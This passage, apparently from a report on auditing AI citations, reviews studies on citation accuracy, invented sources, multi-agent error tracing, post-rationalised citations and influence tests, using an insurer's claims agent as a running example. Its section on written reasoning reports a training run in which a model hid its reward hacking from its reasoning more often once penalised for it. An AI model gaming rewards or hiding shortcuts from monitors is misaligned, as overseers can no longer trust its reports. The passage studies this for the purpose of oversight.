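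Models are also worse at finding the lines that support a claim than at naming the document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required two small open models to follow each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation. They scored the results out of 100, penalising both wrong and missing citations. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 for naming the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages. When software prevented the model from writing any quotation that wasn't in the document, the passage score rose only to 17, since a genuine quotation can still come from the wrong place. Replacing each inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document raised the score to 24, but this lowered the other model's score from 29 to 21.

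The order of the documents mattered too. In the biomedical test, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents. If an insurer's software always lists the engineer's report first, that report may get more citations than its content warrants.

A third approach is to select quotations before writing. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes such a system for summarising news stories:

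1. A model breaks each source into single claims and copies the exact words behind each one.
2. Ordinary software finds those words in the source and stores their position, because models miscount positions. It drops any claim whose quotation it can't find.
3. The system groups claims that state the same fact in different sources.
4. A model writes the summary from selected claims and ends every sentence with their identifiers.
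5. Software removes any sentence whose identifiers don't lead back to a stored passage.

Every remaining sentence can be traced to an exact passage, however badly the models perform. But Guan, who works at the bank UBS, stresses that the passage may not support the sentence. For example, the model may have misread the passage, or the system may have merged different claims. Human annotators judged 89% of the system's claims fully supported.

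Guan also ran the same system with citations attached after writing. Precision, the share of citations that support their claims, fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of sentences had no citation. Selecting quotations first therefore mainly ensures that every sentence has something to check, though it also makes checking faster. Annotators needed 31 seconds per claim when a citation named a document, 14 seconds when it named a passage, and 9 seconds with Guan's system, which cites shorter passages. The system adds 65 seconds of computing per summary, so it saves time compared with citing whole documents once a reader checks three claims. It also costs about eight times as much as a single request to a model, which is worth paying for a disputed payment but not for a summary that nobody will check.

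The fourth approach returns positions in a document that the developer supplies. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes software that divides a plain-text document into sentences. The model cites one or more of these sentences in a fixed format, and the software converts the citation into the quoted words and their character positions. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a claim about the grass comes back with the first sentence and the positions 0 to 20. The insurer could compare the quotation with the characters at those positions in its stored copy without using a model.

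Anthropic states that its citations feature cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied. A citation therefore shows that the source exists and that the model received it, but the model still chooses which sentence to cite. Citations to PDFs give only page numbers, and the feature can't cite scanned pages without extractable text. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for every value a developer asks for, and its Managed Agents service doesn't support the feature.

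The positions in OpenAI's web search citations instead mark the part of the answer that a citation belongs to. The citation gives only the source's address and title, so the reader has to search the whole page. Without a snapshot, the reader may be searching a page that has changed since the agent saw it. OpenAI also offers a list of every address the model consulted. An insurer should store that list too, because an uncited page may have influenced the answer.

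### Recall and precision in a four-sentence answer

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the insurer's agent writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer inspected the roof in March 2024. | Engineer's report | Yes |
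| The policy covers storm damage. | Policy terms | Yes |
| The repair will cost $8,400. | Web page | No, it lists only typical prices |
| The policy excludes ordinary wear. | None | No source cited |

Two of the four sentences have a citation that supports them, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. The policy terms would support the fourth sentence, but it doesn't count toward recall because the agent didn't cite them.

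An agent can easily raise either score without improving the other. If it deleted the citation to the web page, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the repair cost would be no better supported. If it cited all three sources after every sentence, recall would rise to 75%, because the fourth sentence would now have a citation to the policy terms. But only three of the 12 citations would support their sentences, so precision would fall to 25%.

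Comparing studies also requires care because researchers count citations differently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), for example, defines precision as the number of supporting documents divided by the number of cited documents. A report that cites one good document 20 times and one bad document once would score 50% by that formula, and about 95% if each citation counted separately.

Guan credits ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, with introducing an automated version of both measures. This version uses a model to judge entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. According to Rao and colleagues, ALCE showed that even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support half the time. That figure is for models from 2023, but researchers still use the measures.

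### Working links and unsupported facts

Agents that search the web are hard to score because their sources are live pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. An ordinary program, without a language model, matched each link to the sentence it followed and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Software then fetched the page and checked whether the link worked. An AI judge decided whether the page covered the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts. These are the results for seven of the models:

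| Model | Questions that produced valid citations | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
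| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The judge found support for fewer than half of GPT-5.4's statements, but a reader who clicked a few of the links would find working pages on the right topic and might reasonably trust the report. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on supported facts, so newer models were not always better.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could call their tools. The share of supported facts fell as the limit rose:

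| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The drop was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The "42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of the two, so it is also in percentage points. The shares of working links and on-topic pages both stayed above 92% throughout.

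The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages confuses facts from different ones. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The researchers don't report how many reports or citations they used to calculate each percentage, so a few bad reports could have caused GPT-5.4's sudden fall at 150 calls.

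The main results have weaknesses too. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, when it rated relevance. The paper mentions this limit only for relevance, but if it also applied when the judge checked facts, the judge would have failed any claim whose support came later on the page. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false. And the program may have matched a link to earlier sentences that the link wasn't intended to support.

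Onweller and colleagues don't name the judge model. They adjusted it after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, but report no rate of agreement. The number of questions is also unclear, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't come from 130 questions but could come from 30. All the authors work at PwC, which sells auditing and consulting and could benefit if companies believe that AI reports need outside checks.

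Several of these problems would make supported facts look rarer than they are, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a citation fails. The comparison is also dated, because OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for web research. Still, the overstated claims that Singha Roy and colleagues found in Luna 5.6's reports suggest that newer models still have the problem.

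### Invented addresses and wrong papers

Rao and colleagues also found that research agents, which search in many steps, invented a combined 10.7% of the web addresses they supplied, compared with a combined 4.8% for models that answer after a single search. But the agents' rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 addresses and invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight single-search models.

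The figures have two other problems. The addresses listed for the ten models add up to 23,269, not the 53,090 in the abstract. Rao and colleagues also call their rates lower bounds, although dead pages that were never archived push the rates up.

In a second test, they collected 168,021 web addresses from three later models' answers to questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, so an overall average may be a poor guide to any one use.

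Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests an address and searches the Wayback Machine for it, and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10% to 20% of addresses, the check was inconclusive, often because the site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

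This repair tests only whether a page exists, so an agent could replace a dead link with a working one that doesn't support the sentence, and the new link would still pass the tool's check.

Invented identifiers were rare in Jeong's biomedical audit, OpenBioRQ, probably because the three audited agents could search databases that return real ones. GLM-5.1 was the exception. About 15% of its identifiers didn't exist, and most of them were clinical trial numbers it had supplied from its training.

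Citing the wrong paper was much more common. The AI judge found that 15.9% of real citations didn't support their claims, 46.7% supported them only in part, and 37.4% supported them fully. Precision is therefore about 37% if an overseer counts only full support, and 84% if partial support also counts.

The judge usually read only a paper's title and abstract, so it could have missed support in the main text. But when Jeong had 149 citations judged against the full text, the share of wrong papers was almost the same, at 16.1%. The main judge was also GLM-5.1, one of the audited models, although it gave itself the worst score. A stronger reason for caution is that people without medical expertise flagged fewer errors when they checked a sample. Their agreement with the AI judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.51 in another, where 0 is the agreement expected by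 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two AI judges agreed more closely with each other, at 0.755, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Jeong also found errors in the audit. The first version of the program treated a paper as nonexistent when a database temporarily refused the request, which inflated the count of invented identifiers more than tenfold. An overseer should repeat a failed look-up before accusing an agent of inventing a source.

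An overseer also can't safely use another model's cited answer as the answer key. Jeong had models write reference answers to the same questions. Nearly all the identifiers in those answers were real, but about 74% of around 360 sampled citations didn't support the claims they were cited for.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

All these studies compare a finished answer with its sources, so they can find a bad citation but can't show which step introduced the error. This matters when several agents share the work. In a typical research system, a searcher finds pages and returns excerpts or summaries, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report.

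Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, test each agent only against what it received. They assume that those inputs are accurate and correctly cited, so that an agent doesn't get the blame for a mistake it inherited. For each sentence an agent writes, an AI judge follows five steps:

1. It finds every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
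2. It identifies the citations that belong to each supporting passage.
3. It removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

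In one example of insufficient citations, a researcher agent wrote that PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gave the sum, but the percentage came from other documents, which the agent didn't cite. In an example of an uncited output, the researcher's note cited a shareholder letter by the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, but the orchestrator paraphrased the note and dropped the citation.

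Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in a finished report by starting with the orchestrator. If its sentence passes their test, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the test. They tried this on three open-source systems, using 20 research questions and up to 10 sentences per agent for each question.

| | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent (ModelScope) | TrajectoryKit |
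|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Researcher's sentences with an error | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with an error | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100.0% |
| Final errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but received only 14.8% of the blame. This is partly because many of its notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing stops at the first failing agent it reaches. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method assigns all the blame to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's 84.7% share therefore helps show where to begin repairs, but it doesn't show that the earlier agents are sound.

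Agents made fewer mistakes when they worked from one page at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of excerpts from single pages had an error, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several pages. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in summaries of single pages had errors. The strength of the model also seems to matter. TrajectoryKit ran a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage, and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to real sources. But Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap models within a system, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the design.

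To check the AI judge, two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label exactly matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. Its kappa was 0.62, only somewhat lower than the 0.71 between the first two people. Nobody checked the judge's labels for the other two systems.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes for AI-Q, using 50 questions. The first added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The second replaced the researcher's notes with the original excerpts from the pages the notes cited.

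| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| With excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

The quality scores of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors of the recall figures are between three and four points, so a gain of five points could be partly luck. The gain in precision from using excerpts is more convincing, at 6.5 points with standard errors of two to three. The insurer could easily try both repairs on its own claims, but the instruction works only if the model follows it, while software can carry out the replacement.

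### Hand-offs and chain of custody

When a researcher agent sends notes to an orchestrator, a signature on them would show only who sent them, because the notes are a new text. By contrast, when an evidence clerk gives a chemist a sealed bag, both can sign for the same powder.

In one AI-Q run, a search service summarised news about the US Space Force's new office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The summary added a claim, found in none of the pages, that the office would put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator included a milder version in its report, so the reader got a false statement with links to real articles. The researcher and the orchestrator each passed their own tests because they had faithfully used what they received.

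A custody record for agents would need to keep the original excerpt, its source and its hash through each hand-off, even if an agent also writes a summary. The next agent's software could then check the excerpt against its hash, and a reader could compare the sentence in the final output with the excerpt. This resembles the archival rule that custodians must record how a copy relates to what they received.

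*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes checks that resemble a custody form. An agent's output passes only if its claim is readable, its support status, source and evidence match what the agent received, and it correctly lists and counts the earlier hand-offs. These checks can catch a lost or altered source, but they don't reassess whether the evidence supports the claim.

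Ordinary software can lose the record too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a step that merged an agent's stored lessons. The step kept only the details on a fixed list and silently dropped the rest, including how many earlier lessons supported each merged one. An automatic test now checks that the count survives. In MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the identifiers of internal notes instead of web pages. Those identifiers are meaningless to a reader who doesn't have the notes.

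An agent can also cite a work that it knows only through another source. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) reports a very small pilot in which 20 of 33 citations named works that the agent had not retrieved. For each of those 20, the agent had taken all or part of the claim from an intermediary. The reviewer compared 15 of them with excerpts from the cited works, and the excerpts fully supported only two. If the insurer's agent knows the engineer's report only through a web page, it should cite the web page and say that the page describes the report.

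Even a complete record of hand-offs can't correct a citation that was wrong from the start. In another AI-Q run, a researcher gave figures for pension funds' infrastructure investments and cited an OECD report that didn't support them. The orchestrator passed on the figures and the citation unchanged, so an auditor who checked only that hand-off would find nothing wrong.

### What a matching source leaves open

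If the insurer checks every hand-off and confirms that the engineer's report gives the inspection date, the citation is correct, but the agent may still have taken the date from somewhere else. OpenAI's technical reference describes a web citation as a resource "used to generate" the response, but the citation contains only the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the answer, none of which can establish that the model used the page.

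Hirsch and colleagues found a case in which AI-Q's orchestrator wrote a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and included details that none of its inputs contained. Their test classed the sentence as a hallucination, but some of those details do appear on the cited page. The researchers suspect that these came from the model's training. Someone who compared only those details with the page would have found them supported.

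In the roof example, the agent could also have copied the inspection date from the request at event 1 and then cited the report because it seemed to fit, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Its sentence would still match the report.

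## Experiments on whether a cited source was used

A citation can match its source and still be unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

1. The system retrieved the source and gave it to the model.
2. The source supports the statement.
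3. The source causally affected the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes "Berlin" from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead produces an answer learned in training, then finds the first document to support it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Post-rationalisation can also lead to a wrong citation, if the model picks the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who checks the cited document can catch only this last error.

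According to Wallat and colleagues, if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the statement or make the model rely on something else. Abbas and colleagues tested this by putting false dates into the retrieved passages. Wallat and colleagues tested a second prediction, that adding irrelevant text to another document should not move the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

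### The first planting test

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. For each question, the model received five passages from Wikipedia. Following Cohere's procedure, it chose which passages to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer again with citations.

The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again. A phrase without context supports nothing, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

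The paper's abstract describes this result too broadly, as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the rate at which one 2024 model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The rate also excludes the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer. The researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents with nothing planted in them.

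### Four planted words and a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added the missing comparison. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on free computing time. The model had to answer from five passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

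They did this for every usable sentence. A program picked the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. After the second run, the program found the sentence most similar to the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage. The control was a run on the same passages without the four words. Khan and Bhuyan subtract one rate from the other:

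Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of sentences that cite the altered passage after planting. The second is the share that cite the same passage when nobody has planted anything. The difference, Attr, is the effect of the planted words. These are the results for the baseline model:

| Dataset | Kind of passage | Planted | Control | Attr (percentage points) |
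|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9 |

For NQ, the rate is 52 out of 371, or 14.0%. The control rate is 0 out of 371, or 0%, so Attr is 14.0 percentage points.

The zeros in the control column follow from the design. Removing the four words restored the original input exactly, and the model always picked its most probable next word, so it repeated its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passage because that answer did not cite it.

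The control matters more when the words go into a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. On NQ, 58 of 69 answers (84.1%) cited such a passage somewhere after planting, but all 69 had cited it before planting, so Attr is 84.1 − 100, or −15.9 points. The 84.1% reflects only how Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages. When they counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the four words, the rate was 9 of 69, or 13.0%, with a control rate of zero.

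Khan and Bhuyan also scored every sentence, including those where the four words did not reappear. The words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing is planted, because the model originally wrote them. The drop from 57% to 14% does not show that citations have become more faithful, since the two studies used different models, planted different phrases and counted differently.

According to the abstract, about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the questions based on Wikipedia. That rate fits NQ and HAGRID but not QAMPARI, where it is one in eleven. Across all three, 145 of 1,123 sentences (about one in eight) followed the planted words. The much lower rate on RAGTruth may be due to its web text or its longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell which. An insurer would have to run the test on its own documents to learn its rate.

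### Whether training for correct answers helps

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program rewards the agent by comparing its final answer with a known correct one, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained this way from their baseline model: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The table gives each agent's Attr minus the baseline's, in percentage points, so a negative number would mean the agent followed the planted words less often.

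| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points. That increase was not significant under either of two other ways of measuring the effect.

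This is to be expected. An agent that finds the right answer receives the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one, so training gives it no incentive to change how it cites.

The study could have missed a modest improvement. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On NQ and HAGRID, an improvement that large would cut the baseline's rate roughly in half. The setup was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several steps but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline, and the questions it skipped may have been the hardest to cite correctly.

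Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the reward, so that an agent loses points whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would at least reward the right kind of behaviour, but they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so an agent might learn only to ignore stray text there.

### Prior knowledge or matching words?

The planting test doesn't establish where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may have used information about Ledger from its training. It may equally have taken its answer from the information about Ledger in passage 1, then chosen its citation by matching words. Either way, the citation would move to passage 4.

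Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited passage 4 because it was following instructions. They had told it to use only the passages, and after planting, passage 4 does contain words from the answer. This explanation is unconvincing in the Joker example, because the planted words stop before they name the role. With a shorter sentence, however, the four planted words might contain the whole answer. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often this happened.

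The test shows that the model sometimes chooses a citation by its wording, which makes the citation weak evidence of where the answer came from. It does not show that the original citation was unfaithful. The model cited the article about Ledger before anyone altered passage 4, and it may well have used that article.

An experimenter has to change the fact itself to detect prior knowledge, as Abbas and colleagues did. Their rates of answering from memory, at most 15.7%, measure something different from Khan and Bhuyan's rates, though the numbers look similar. A model could take every answer from the passages and still cite by matching words, or it could answer from memory and happen to cite a passage that the planted words don't affect.

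### What happens inside a model when it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) took a more direct approach by examining the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", together with one document. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a similar sentence without the answer. They told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

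A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. van Dort and Heuss copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to cite. This technique is called activation patching. Their measure, which can be written D, is the model's preference for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. The score for each patch is:

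Score = (D after patching − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second raises D from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, which means the component restored half of the difference.

Many components in the early, middle and late layers contributed to citation, and none controlled it alone. Even so, corrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour.

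The most revealing effect was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that word could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks "Uganda" as a name that has already appeared in the document, and that this mark later helps trigger the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. One would expect them to matter more if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

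Adjusting the output of some of the model's components also changed how often it cited, without retraining. Multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2 made the model supply more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers stayed almost as accurate. Turning other components down removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. The first result suggests that a developer could make a model cite more without making it rely more on its documents.

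The evidence that citing is separate from answering is incomplete. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot show how much the two processes overlap. They also report a cluster of late effects at the position of the answer, which does not fit well with their conclusion that the answer matters little. A useful further test would give the model a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited it, matching names would be enough to produce a citation. Larger models may cite differently.

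If the storm-damage agent works in the same way, it might cite the engineer's report because the report and the request both give the policyholder's address. It would then cite the report no matter where it had found the date.

### Removing a source to see what changes

Few insurers can inspect their agent's activations, because a supplier usually runs the model. They can still remove a source, run the agent again and compare the results. In ProvenAI, the system described in the first section, Faizan and Alharthi score the influence of each document by how much the output changes without it:

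φ = 0.8 × Δa + 0.2 × Δc

Δa measures how much the answer's wording changed. It is the fraction of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them. Δc is the same calculation for the two lists of citations.

Suppose that with all the sources, the agent writes "The roof was last inspected in March 2024" and cites the engineer's report. Without the report, it writes "The roof was last inspected in 2023" and cites the web page. The two sentences contain 9 different words in total and share 6 of them, so Δa is 1/3. They share no citations, so Δc is 1. The score is 0.8/3 + 0.2, or about 0.47.

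If removing the web page instead gives "Engineers most recently checked the roof in March 2024", and the answer still cites the report, only 5 of 12 words match the original. Δa is then 7/12, Δc is 0, and the score is again about 0.47. A wrong date and a harmless rewording get the same score, so an overseer who cares about the date should compare the dates rather than the full wording.

Faizan and Alharthi would have preferred to measure changes in the model's probabilities for each next word, but their software did not provide those probabilities. Comparing only the finished text can miss an effect. If removing a document lowers the probability of the chosen word from 90% to 60%, the model still writes that word and the score stays at zero.

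ProvenAI then compares each document's score with a cut-off and gives the document one of four verdicts. The last column shows how many of the ten documents in the Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood example received each verdict.

| Verdict | Did the answer cite it? | Did its score reach the cut-off? | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Hallucinated citation | Yes | No | 1 |
| Uncited influential | No | Yes | 7 |
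| Low influence | No | No | 1 |

"Hallucinated citation" is a misleading name, because the document exists, the model received it, and the benchmark lists it as one of the two that support the answer. Its score was probably not low either, since the paper's average score is 0.97 out of a possible 1. If that average covers all ten documents, even the lowest must have scored at least 0.65, allowing for rounding, because the other nine could not exceed 1. Removing almost any document therefore seems to have changed nearly all the wording, and the verdict reflects a small difference between high scores.

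Faizan and Alharthi also ran ProvenAI on 7,405 questions, but they switched off the removal test for that run. With ten documents, the test requires about 11 answers per question instead of one. The run therefore measures how often the system answered correctly and cited the expected documents, but not how often uncited documents influence an answer.

### When two sources contain the same fact

Removing one source at a time fails to reveal a source's influence when another source contains the same information. Suppose the engineer's report and the request at event 1 both give March 2024. If the insurer removes either one, the agent takes the date from the other and the sentence doesn't change. Both sources therefore appear to have no influence, although the date disappears if the insurer removes them together.

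The insurer could test every combination of sources, but each added source doubles the number of combinations. Three sources have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024. ContextCite, an earlier method that Faizan and Alharthi describe, removes random combinations and fits a simple formula that gives each source a weight. Suppose the software keeps or drops each source with equal chance. The agent then gives the date in every run that includes the report, and in half of the runs without it, because half of those include the request. The report's weight is the difference, 0.5, and the request gets the same weight by the same reasoning. The method now identifies both sources as influential, but the equal weights can't show which one the agent used on the day of the claim.

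Changing the date can be a better way than removing it to find out which source the agent used. The insurer could put March 2021 in the report and March 2022 in the request, then see which year the agent gives. If the agent still writes 2024, it must have got the date somewhere else, such as from memory. But the agent may notice that its sources disagree and change its behavior, for instance by preferring the more official document. The insurer should therefore swap the two dates and repeat the test several times.

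### Whether written reasoning can replace these tests

All these tests require new runs, but an agent's written reasoning may already be in its log, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the storm-damage agent wrote "the engineer's report gives March 2024" before drafting its sentence, the insurer might think the date came from that report.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests of such reasoning. Researchers added a hint about the answer to a question and looked for cases where the model changed its answer to match. The hint had clearly influenced those answers, so a full account of the reasoning would include it. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not always mention it. Wallat and colleagues had modelled their citation test on earlier experiments of this type.

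A later case suggests that training can make the omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

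Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

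The same could happen with sources. If an insurer trained its agent with a penalty for reasoning that relied on web pages, the agent might learn to stop mentioning web pages while still using them. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model with that ability could more easily leave out a source.

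Written reasoning is still worth storing. Even at the end of Google's run, the model disclosed 63.6% of its shortcuts, so a reader of the reasoning would have caught most of them. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from July 2025, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning remains effective when a task requires several steps. It also describes training models to admit to shortcuts, which cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. The penalty in Google's run had the opposite effect, which suggests that disclosure depends heavily on what developers reward.

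An insurer could therefore expect to learn more from the agent's reasoning about the $8,400 payment than from its reasoning about the inspection date. To calculate a payment, the agent may have to write down the repair estimate, subtract the excess and check the policy limit, and an overseer can look for each figure in the sources. Copying a date takes one step, which the model can do without writing anything down. In both cases, an overseer can learn more from the mention of a source than from its omission. The insurer should investigate at once if the agent writes that it followed an instruction on the web page, but the page may have influenced the payment even if the agent doesn't mention it.

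### Whether the cause matters if the source supports the claim

There is a reasonable case for ignoring influence. A policyholder who wants to know when the engineer inspected the roof can read the report, and if the date is there, it doesn't matter how the agent found it. People often cite sources they didn't learn the claim from. A lawyer who remembers a legal rule looks for a case to cite, and a judge cares whether the case supports the rule, not whether the lawyer learned the rule from it. Support is also easier to check. One person can compare a sentence with a passage in seconds, while every test of influence described here needs extra runs or access to the model, and researchers still disagree about what some of the results mean.

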